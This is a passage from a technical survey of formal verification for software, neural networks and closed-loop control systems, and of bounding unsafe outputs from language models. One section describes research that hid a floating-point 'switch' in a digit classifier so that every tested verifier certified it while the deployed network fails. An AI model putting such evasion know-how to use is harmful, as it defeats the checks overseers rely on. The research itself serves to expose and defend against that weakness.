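When several parts of a program run at once, its behaviour depends on the order of their steps as well as on the input, and a tester normally controls only the input. Testers at NASA and Amazon missed bugs that appeared only when the steps ran in an unusual order, even though they were looking for such bugs. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of people and one company, but the explanation is simple enough that the advantage of exhaustive analysis is probably real. Runtime analysis gave NASA much of the same benefit with far less work, so it makes sense to use it first, as Brat and colleagues recommend.

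In sequential software, the input usually determines the whole run, so when a solver finds a suspicious input, running the program on it shows whether the bug is real. Combined tools do best on this kind of software. Beyer and Lemberger left out concurrent programs, so their 2025 result doesn't contradict the rover result. Rushby's claim still looks right for concurrent designs, but for sequential code the best testing tools have caught up with model checkers by adopting their methods.

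These results don't carry over to learned systems. In all the studies, a bug was a mistake that a programmer or designer could correct, and there was a clear rule for recognising it, such as that the program must not deadlock, lose data or call an error function. The developers of an image classifier have no such rule for most photographs, and they already know that it gets some wrong, so one more error gives them little new information. They need to know its failure rate, and none of these studies measured one. A classifier's errors also rarely come from one faulty condition that a solver could pick out, because each answer combines thousands or millions of small calculations.

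The results are still relevant to the ordinary code around a learned component. K9's executive carried out plans that another program had made, and a deadlock could have stopped the rover halfway through even a perfect plan.

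## Proving properties of a neural network

Nobody has to write a model of a neural network, which is an advantage over the software in those experiments. Once training has ended, a network is a fixed list of numbers, its weights, plus a fixed rule for using them. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and the rule are a complete mathematical description of the network, and a tool can read it from the same file that engineers install in the product. The remaining gap between model and system comes mostly from how the computer does its arithmetic.

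A behaviour is also very short, just an input and the resulting output. The specification requires every input in a given region to produce one of a set of acceptable outputs. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image made by lightening or darkening each pixel of one cat photo by up to two brightness levels, with "cat" as the only acceptable output. Researchers call this property local robustness. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can take five values, the region contains 5^3,072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits, so the analysis has to be symbolic.

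### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons whose outputs it adds:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1, but a tool has to calculate this.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges of values through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property, because the sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. The corridor abstraction introduced the same kind of error when it combined a start in cell 0 with a move from cell 499.

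One remedy is to split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the first neuron gives x and the second gives 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, the roles are reversed and y again lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

Another remedy is to remember how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and the graph of ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

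y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the proof needs no split. This is a linear relaxation. In general, if the sum z going into a neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. The tool chooses the α that gives the best final bound. If z can't change sign, the neuron is decided, meaning its output is exactly z or exactly 0, and no precision is lost.

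Bounding each neuron with lines is not always precise enough, however. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, but a tool using these bounds cannot prove that it never exceeds x by more than 0.1. At x = 0, the bounds allow the first neuron to be 0.5 and the second to be 0, so the tool can only prove that the expression exceeds x by at most 0.5. Splitting on the sign of x allows the tool to prove that the expression always equals x.

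### Branch and bound

The leading tools combine the two remedies:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole region. If they satisfy the specification, stop.
2. Otherwise, search for a real counterexample. If there is one, report it.
3. Pick an undecided neuron and make two branches, one in which its sum is positive and one in which it is negative. Alternatively, cut the input region in half.
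4. Repeat for each branch. The property holds once every branch has a proof.

With k undecided neurons there can be 2^k branches, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. The real number is usually far smaller, because fixing one neuron narrows the ranges of others and decides some of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled the rest.

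They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, even for simple networks and properties, so no known method is fast in every case. A set of test problems from the annual competition for these tools illustrates the difficulty. Each problem encodes a logic puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false variables as a ReLU network that gives a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists don't think is possible. Several tools nevertheless solved all 100 puzzles in 2026, so the theorem is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify.

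### Merging neurons

Another way to reduce the work is to make the network smaller. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network never exceeds a limit, neither does the original.

Suppose a network calculates

8 × ReLU(4a − b) + 4 × ReLU(2a − 3b)

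for inputs a and b between 0 and 1. Raising either neuron raises the output. The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights, which are 4 and −1, and the sum of the outgoing weights, which is 12:

12 × ReLU(4a − b).

Because a and b are never negative, the smaller network's output is at least as large as the original's. Its maximum is 48, so the original can't exceed 50. But the smaller network is too crude to prove that the original can't exceed 45. It gives 48 at a = 1 and b = 0, where the original gives only 40, so this counterexample is spurious. The tool then undoes the merger, using the same kind of refinement loop as model checkers. In a larger network it would undo only some of the mergers.

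Some neurons raise the output along one path and lower it along another, and merging them would break the guarantee. The tool first replaces each neuron with up to four copies that each have only one kind of effect, which makes the network larger before merging shrinks it. In one experiment, networks of about 310 neurons ended up with 269 on average, only 13% fewer, and that average excludes runs that didn't finish. The method was still faster than the tool it was built on in most cases.

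The best tools now keep the whole network and rely on branch and bound. Merging neurons may be more useful for producing proofs that a second program can check, since a smaller network should need a shorter proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes such a method, which must also prove that the smaller network over-approximates the larger one.

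### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, tools built to prove properties of neural networks could handle perhaps 10 or 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. Reluplex handled 300 neurons in six layers. It treats the weighted sums as linear equations and solves them with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It ignores the ReLUs at first, then corrects those whose values are wrong.

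Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the two-neuron network above, asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Every value starts at 0. The tool raises y to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's output up to 0.5. That output no longer matches the neuron's input, so the tool raises both the input and x to 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, for which its output of 0 is already correct. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is an answer. The tool didn't have to split, because it splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

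The 300-neuron networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones turning advice to avoid other aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks replaced the table and took up less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores each of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

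Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/p rule, even if none had failed, this would show only that failures occur less than about once in 500,000 encounters, assuming that the simulated encounters resembled real ones. Reluplex could prove that some failures never occur. It proved that none of the 42 networks to which the property applied ever advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within the ranges of distance and speed that the specification covers. It proved another property, about distant and slow aircraft, in 41 of 45 cases, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.

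A third property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex correctly found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers later decided that this behavior was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The failed proof was the only reason they discovered that the specification was wrong.

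### What the tools could prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares tools every year on equally expensive hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 regular sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent.

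The 94% is a little flattering, because almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. These are the winner's results on some of the other sets:

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
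| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The aircraft networks are no longer hard to verify. Three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those for the one property on which Reluplex had made no progress.

The number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved every property posed for it, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons decided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained open. Their layers, which are the same kind used in language models, multiply variables together and apply functions that are harder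 to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is. The organisers of the transformer set had also removed the easy cases, so the shares in the table don't represent typical images.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. This may be a real advance, but a mistake on these problems couldn't have shown up, because the designers had removed nearly all the images with counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but an answer of "no counterexample exists" has to be taken on trust. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, in some cases because a counterexample was missing or invalid. Checkable proofs, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, would help a lot.

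No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the traffic-sign networks. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them, so the main problem is that these networks aren't robust. Their designers had rounded nearly all the weights to +1 or −1 to save memory.

### Proofs about real numbers

Most of these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, the next number that can be represented after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. A computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216 therefore gets 0 in this format, but 1 in the 64-bit format. The order also matters, since subtracting first gives 1 in either format.

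Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built this sum into a neuron that acted as a hidden switch. Their network recognised handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 64-bit arithmetic. Another version reacted to the order of additions, which depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On one graphics processor, its accuracy was 98.11% when it received ten images together and 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

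They then ran eight verifiers, including earlier components of α,β-CROWN, on five such networks and one from earlier work. Every verifier missed at least two of the switches and certified images that the network gets wrong in some setting. More careful arithmetic inside the verifiers wouldn't have helped, because they were bounding the exact network, and the deployed network is a different function.

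This is a serious problem for someone who buys a network from a supplier they don't trust. It probably matters much less for an honestly trained network, since rounding errors are tiny and can change the answer only when two classes have almost the same score. But inputs that produce such close scores exist, and an attacker can look for them. Szász and colleagues cite work that produced wrong answers just by changing the order of additions.

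The remedy is to verify the network as it will run, with the same precision and order of additions, and to round every bound outwards. This is possible if the hardware always adds in the same order. It also ties the proof to one setup, so a new processor or library version may require a new proof.

Rounding has also caused scoring problems in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the specification, so the judges could count two tools as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it violates the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network themselves.

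### Proof and attack on the same networks

An attack searches for an input that falsifies a property of a network. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels step by step in the direction that most reduces the correct answer's lead, and moves the image back into the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside. The share of test images proven robust is a lower limit on the share that are robust. The share that the network still classifies correctly under attack is an upper limit, because a better attack might cause more errors.

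The distance between these limits can be large. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks that classify small colour images, with changes of up to two brightness levels per pixel and 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. The narrower network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% robust and left 6.6% undecided. For the wider network the figures were 85.4%, 60.3% and 14.3%. Misclassified images are their own counterexamples, so all the undecided images must be correctly classified ones that survived the search. Adding them to the proved ones gives upper limits of

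66.0 + 6.6 = 72.6% for the narrower network and

60.3 + 14.3 = 74.6% for the wider one.

The narrower network has more images that were proved robust, while the wider one has more images on which no attack succeeded. Which network is more robust depends on the undecided images.

The competition offers some evidence about the undecided images. It included a deliberately simple tool that runs the standard attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting. Its attack found all 33 of the counterexamples that the winner found on the classifiers with 100 classes, and all 11 on a set of problems that includes the two networks above. If there were many more counterexamples among the undecided images, the stronger tools should have found some that the simple attack missed. Most of the undecided images are therefore probably robust, and the wider network is probably the better one, although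 all these tools search in similar ways and could miss the same counterexamples.

The attack did worse on other networks. It found only 38 of the 47 violations in the aircraft networks. In a set where the designers had hidden counterexamples, it found none, while the winner found 45. Surviving an attack is decent evidence about an ordinary image classifier, but almost none if someone may have tampered with the network.

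Training networks to be easier to verify also makes them less accurate. The networks in this comparison were trained with a method that favours narrow bounds, and when the permitted change was eight brightness levels instead of two, they classified only about 57% of the images correctly. Ordinary networks get well over 90% of these images right. With this much change, the tool proved robustness for about 35% of the images and left just over 1% undecided, so a better verifier could add little more than one percentage point, and any larger gain would have to come from better networks.

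### Inputs outside the proved regions

A proof of local robustness covers one test image and its near-copies. If the camera moves slightly or a cloud passes, many pixels change by far more than two brightness levels, so the proof doesn't cover the new photo. One set of problems in the competition uses camera movement, and the winner proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are on the scale of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

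Making the regions larger doesn't solve the problem. A region large enough to contain every photo of a cat would also contain photos of dogs, and "cat", like "pedestrian", has no precise definition. Local robustness avoids these problems by assuming that the right answer doesn't change within a tiny distance of an image a person has labelled.

The proofs do support a statistical claim about new images. If 66.0% of 10,000 test images have a proof, then about 66% of new images from the same source would have one, give or take one percentage point. But this doesn't tell us which new images are robust. A verifier could check each image as it arrives, but only if the system can wait for the answer, which may take minutes or never come.

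Proofs are more useful when a network has a few inputs with a clear meaning. Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Machine Learning Systems* that verification of networks usually covers bounded regions rather than all inputs. For ACAS Xu, though, a region can be "every aircraft beyond this distance and below this speed", which includes encounters that nobody has ever simulated. Another set of problems in the competition requires proofs over the entire range of states of simple control tasks with two to six variables, and the winner settled all 12 problems.

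Researchers have tried to get the same benefit for images by putting a second network, a generator, in front of the classifier. The generator produces an image from a few numbers, such as how far a handwritten digit leans, so a region of those numbers represents a set of images. The winner proved 64 of 72 such properties and refuted the other eight. But these proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. The generator is a model of the world, so somebody has to compare its images with those from a real camera.

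## Verifying a control system that contains a neural network

A proof about a network covers one calculation, from an input to an output. But a collision avoidance network runs once a second, and its advice changes where the aircraft will be the next time it runs. A drone that uses the ACAS Xu networks may still hit another aircraft, despite Reluplex's proofs about them, because the drone turns too slowly or because the networks reverse their advice five seconds later.

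To rule that out, engineers have to analyse the controller in a closed loop, together with the surroundings its actions change. They need a model of how the vehicle moves, what its sensors report, how long a pilot or a brake takes to respond, and what other vehicles do. The network may be the only part of the loop for which they have an exact description.

### Calculating where the system can go

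Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analyse a car that has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Twenty times a second, a controller sets the brakes to a value u between 0 (off) and 1 (full). If the obstacle is d metres away and the car's speed is v metres per second, the next state is

d′ = d − 0.05v

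v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

A reachability calculation follows a whole set of states at once:

1. Start with a box of states, such as distances from 40 to 41 metres and speeds from 10 to 10.5 metres per second.
2. Bound what the sensors can report in those states.
3. Use a network verifier to bound the controller's output for all those reports. Suppose u lies between 0.3 and 0.5.
4. Put the extreme values into the equations. The new box has distances from 39.48 to 40.5 metres and speeds from 9.74 to 10.29.
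5. If the new box contains a collision, stop without a proof. Otherwise repeat from step 2 until the car has stopped.

If no box contains a collision, the car is safe whichever state in the first box it starts from. But the width of the speed range has grown from 0.5 to 0.55, because the calculation pairs the fastest car with the gentlest braking, even though the real controller may brake fast cars hardest. Over dozens of steps, such errors add up, and a box can come to contain a collision that the real system would never reach.

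Engineers can start with smaller boxes, which requires more calculations. They can also preserve the connection between speed and braking by treating several steps as one large network, as *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) does. Or they can work backwards from the collisions to find the states that lead to them.

### The lookup table in ACAS X

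ACAS X, the airliner version of the system, tells pilots to climb or descend. It uses a huge table of scores instead of a neural network, but a computer optimised the table, so nobody can check it by reading it. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues developed a method that they think could also work for systems based on machine learning.

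The team first worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, without using the table. A safe region is a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice can't have a near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved this with a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with separate decisions. Advice such as "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" allows infinitely many flight paths, and the proof covers all of them. The team then compared the safe regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points of the table, which required only a little arithmetic at each point instead of a search through every possible future.

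The model assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the other aircraft never changes its vertical speed, and that the sensors are perfect. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the comparison showed a problem at 2.3% of the points, meaning that the table's advice was outside the safe region although other advice would have been inside it. The remaining 97.7% includes points at which no advice would have been inside the region, so it isn't the share of safe points. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports about 15 billion problems among the 196 billion states in which no advice was yet in force, or roughly 8%.

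Most of these problems are probably harmless, because ACAS X avoids disturbing pilots early on and often corrects its advice later. When the team allowed for one later correction, between 32 million and 899 million problems remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

One of the counterexamples is easy to check by hand. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. Another is 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and they will pass each other in 20 seconds. Without advice, the first climbs 660 feet and the second descends 500, so they pass 560 feet apart. The table's advice to the first pilot is not to climb. If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off after about 70 feet, and the other one passes within about 30 feet of its altitude.

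The developers had independently found the same behaviour in their own simulations and were already fixing it. Neither paper reports how many of the other counterexamples were new to the developers, so the study is weak evidence that exhaustive analysis finds problems that simulation misses. The study did affect the design, because a similar counterexample in 2015 led the developers to begin improving how the system estimates the time until two aircraft meet.

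The comparison didn't cover the values that the real system interpolates between the points of its table, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test and not a verification. The assumption about the other aircraft is also a serious limit, since pilots do change course. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) extended the proofs to intruders that manoeuvre.

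### The networks in ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 drone networks prevent collisions. They assumed the easiest conditions they could for the networks, in which the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows all advice immediately and exactly. A system that is unsafe under these conditions is also unsafe in practice.

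Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs, so that the network has only finitely many possible inputs. It then works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into groups. The coarsest grid gave 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the two aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on every grid point in that area and keep the points at which they give the advice that leads to the collision.
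4. Repeat from step 2. If no points remain, the collisions in this group can't happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, they are outside the system's range, so the path is a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

The method found collisions in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding, the original networks also failed. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction but are very different inputs to a network. Proofs about single outputs could easily miss a fault like this, because it shows up in the change from one second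 to the next.

The researchers did get a proof for fast drones, flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to the controller with rounding, so it is useful only if the manufacturer installs the rounding too. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so the analysis would need an extra safety margin to rule out a collision between checks.

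In earlier simulations of 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor errors, the risk of a near collision was about one in 10,000, but it was unclear whether the networks or the sensor errors were responsible. To test simulation under their own assumptions, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the altitudes changed, there were about seven collisions across all 100 batches. The fastest drone in those seven collisions flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. Simulation was therefore enough to show that the system was unsafe, but it gave a misleading picture of the conditions under which collisions could occur.

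### Replacing the camera with error rates

Both aircraft analyses assume that the controller is given the correct position of every object. A car or a taxiing aircraft has to estimate these positions from camera images, and nobody can write down the set of all images of a runway. Even a simple rule, such as stopping at least ten feet from any pedestrian the car detects, involves perception, decision-making and braking. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers describe each of these in different terms, which makes it difficult to prove anything about the whole system.

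Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed the images from the problem. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. They ran it on 11,108 images and counted its mistakes. These are the results for the heading:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
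|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The model replaces the camera and the network with a reading drawn at random at each step according to these probabilities. A model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

The first two steps are simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The chance that the controller turns right is 26.6%, mostly because the network often reads "straight" as "left". The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. The chance that the controller turns right again, past the permitted angle, is 3.7%. Together this gives

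0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01,

so the aircraft turns too far within two steps about once in a hundred attempts. The model is very coarse, with only three headings and five positions, so this isn't an estimate for a real aircraft. But it shows how misreadings combine into a failure, which the accuracy of the network alone doesn't.

The method works for a network of any size, because the model depends only on the number of possible readings. TaxiNet has 24 layers, and the model checker took less than a tenth of a second for a calculation over 30 steps.

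The calculation is exact, but the probabilities in it come from a sample. The 0% in the table means that none of 2,101 images was misread that way. By the 3/p rule, the true rate could still be about 0.14%. The team also calculated confidence intervals for the risk, but these leave out mistakes that never occurred in the sample, and the tool couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours.

In the model, each reading is also independent of the previous one. But if glare causes a misreading, the next image probably has the same glare. The second wrong turn would then be much more likely than 3.7%, and the real risk would be higher than the calculated risk. Păsăreanu and colleagues also acknowledge that the images have to represent the conditions of use, and that these conditions must not change.

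### Generating the images

The alternative is to keep the network and replace only the camera. A second network, the generator, produces the image that the camera would capture in a given state, so the verifier can analyse the generator, controller and vehicle together. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. This makes the proof easier but leaves out changes in light or weather, which are a large part of the problem.

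Akinwande and colleagues add inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. Their proof covers every value in a stated range, whether the conditions change or stay the same from one step to the next. It therefore covers glare that lasts for several images, if the generator can produce glare.

They tested their verifier on the braking car, dividing the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For a version with greyscale images and an older generator, the best previous method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new one decided all of them, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464. It took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, almost all spent on the cells the older method had left undecided. Not every failure means the controller is bad, because no controller can stop a fast car that starts very close to the obstacle.

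They used their own generator for colour images, which nobody had managed to verify at this control rate, and decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours. Nearly all of the remaining cells had yet to be analysed. This is the largest result of its kind so far, though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

The researchers also had to replace the network that the car uses to read distances. The original colour version uses an attention network, the type used in language models. They switched to a simpler type because, in ten hours, their verifier could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with the full-size attention network. However, the simpler network's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the larger one, so choosing a network that is easier to verify may make a car less accurate at reading distances.

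The generator is the weakest part of the argument. It scored 0.82 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical images, compared with 0.49 for the older colour generator. But that score is an average over a sample of images, and no proof connects the generator to a camera. The generator also learned from images made by a driving simulator. The proof covers every state and every permitted lighting condition of the model, but whether it applies to a real car depends on a statistical comparison with real photos, which nobody has yet made.

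### Assuming a limit on the error

Engineers can leave images out of the analysis by assuming that the perception network's error never exceeds a certain limit. If the true distance is between 40 and 41 metres and the error is at most 2 metres, the controller receives a number between 38 and 43. The reachability calculation can then use this range without modelling the camera. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a method that calculates the worst result that any sequence of errors within that limit could cause.

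The 2-metre figure still needs justification, and conformal prediction is one way to provide it. An engineer measures the errors on 999 test images, sorts them, and takes the 990th smallest. The error on a new image from the same source will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 99%.

A two-second stop uses 40 images. If each has a 1% chance of exceeding the error limit, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 40%. To be 99% sure that every image in the stop stays within the limit, the engineer needs a limit that each image has at most a 0.025% chance of exceeding. This takes at least 3,999 test images, and with exactly that number the limit has to be the largest error among them. A limit this wide may make the proof fail. It is usually better to record the largest error in each of 99 complete stops and use the largest of those as the limit, because a new stop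 will stay within it with 99% probability.

The error also tends to depend on the state. A network may misjudge a distant car by several metres and a near one by a few centimetres, so a single error limit would be far too wide for the near car, where precision matters most. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses different limits for different states.

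*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the safety requirement and derives the conditions that TaxiNet's successive estimates must meet for the aircraft to stay safe. These conditions give developers of a perception network a precise specification, which they rarely have. But the developers can only measure how often the network meets it.

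### Searching for failures and repeating them on a track

The final claim about perception is statistical anyway, which raises the question of how much testing alone could achieve. For the greyscale braking car, it achieved a surprising amount. The first step of the procedure, which takes the least computation, simulates many random starts and conditions in each cell. The later steps proved all the remaining cells safe, so the random tests must have found every cell with a failure. The proof took more computation and found no further failures, but without it nobody would have known that none were left.

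Random testing did much worse on ACAS Xu, probably because the ACAS Xu networks depend on seven variables, while the braking car's state has two. With more variables, the same number of tests leaves much larger gaps.

Compositional falsification narrows the search for failures by analyzing the car's behavior and its perception separately. Akinwande and colleagues cite Tommaso Dreossi's work on this method as an example of one analysis directing another. Testers first simulate the car twice, once with perception that is always right and once with perception that is always wrong. The car crashes both times if a pedestrian steps out right in front of it, and neither time if the pedestrian stays on the pavement. Testers can ignore both situations and search for misread images only where the result depends on perception. They then put these images into the full simulation to see whether the car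 crashes. This method can find failures in systems whose networks are too large for any verifier, but it can't prove that there are none.

A simulated crash may also be spurious, which is why the track experiment that Seshia reported is useful. One track run ended in a collision, and the runs also pointed to possible faults in how the car perceived the pedestrian, predicted the pedestrian's movements and planned its own.

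The experiment's percentages come from very few runs, however. Of the unsafe simulations, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. That equals five out of eight, and if the team made only eight such runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%. Roughly 93% of the safe cases stayed safe, which could be 14 out of 15. In that case, up to about 32% of simulations that predicted safety might be wrong. A much larger experiment would be worth the money, since so many safety arguments depend on simulators. The collision needs no larger sample, because it happened to a real car in a situation its developers can recreate.

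## Computing bounds on the behaviour of language models and agents

The networks in those control loops turn a few numbers or a small image into one answer. A language model accepts text of any length and writes a reply, choosing each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. It can give a thousand harmless replies to a prompt and then a harmful one. For a given prompt, a proof therefore has to put limits on the probability of a violation.

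### Why the methods for small networks don't carry over

Even a small language model has about 4 billion weights, some 50,000 times as many as the vision transformers used to test verifiers in 2026. The best verifier that year left more than a third of the problems on those transformers unsolved. A language model also has many more of the attention layers that made them hard to verify.

A verifier for images can cover every small change in brightness, but text has no equivalent, because a small change such as adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that treats the model as a black box, seeing only inputs and outputs, may have to try every text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^165 texts of 32 tokens (a sentence or two).

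"Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers substitute a program that labels each output harmful or not, such as a filter for forbidden words or a trained classifier. A proof then shows how often the program would flag the model's output, which can differ from how often the output is harmful if the program makes mistakes.

### Adding up the probabilities of replies

Language models are easier to analyse than most systems in one respect, because they calculate a probability for each possible next token at every step. Anyone who can read these probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a whole reply, without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

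Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, turned this into a verifier, which they published in December 2025 and revised in November 2026. It explores the tree of possible replies to one prompt:

1. Start with the empty reply. It has probability 1, all of it unexplored.
2. Take the most probable unexplored text. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every next token, and put the longer texts back among the unexplored ones.
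3. If it is a finished reply, check it and add its probability to the satisfying or the violating total.
4. Repeat from step 2 until every unexplored text is less probable than a chosen limit, or the budget runs out.

In the paper's toy example, a user asks for a list of files and the model replies with a command. A reply violates the specification if it contains "rm", which deletes files, or either of two other forbidden strings. On its first run, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "ls", 0.15 to "echo", 0.12 to "rm" and the rest to a few other options. The tool continues with "ls", the most probable option, and finds that "-la" follows it with probability 0.6, so "ls -la" has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. After eight runs, replies that satisfy the specification have a total probability of 0.58, replies that violate it have a total of 0.09, and the remaining 0.33 is unexplored. The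 probability of a violation is therefore between 0.09 and 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42.

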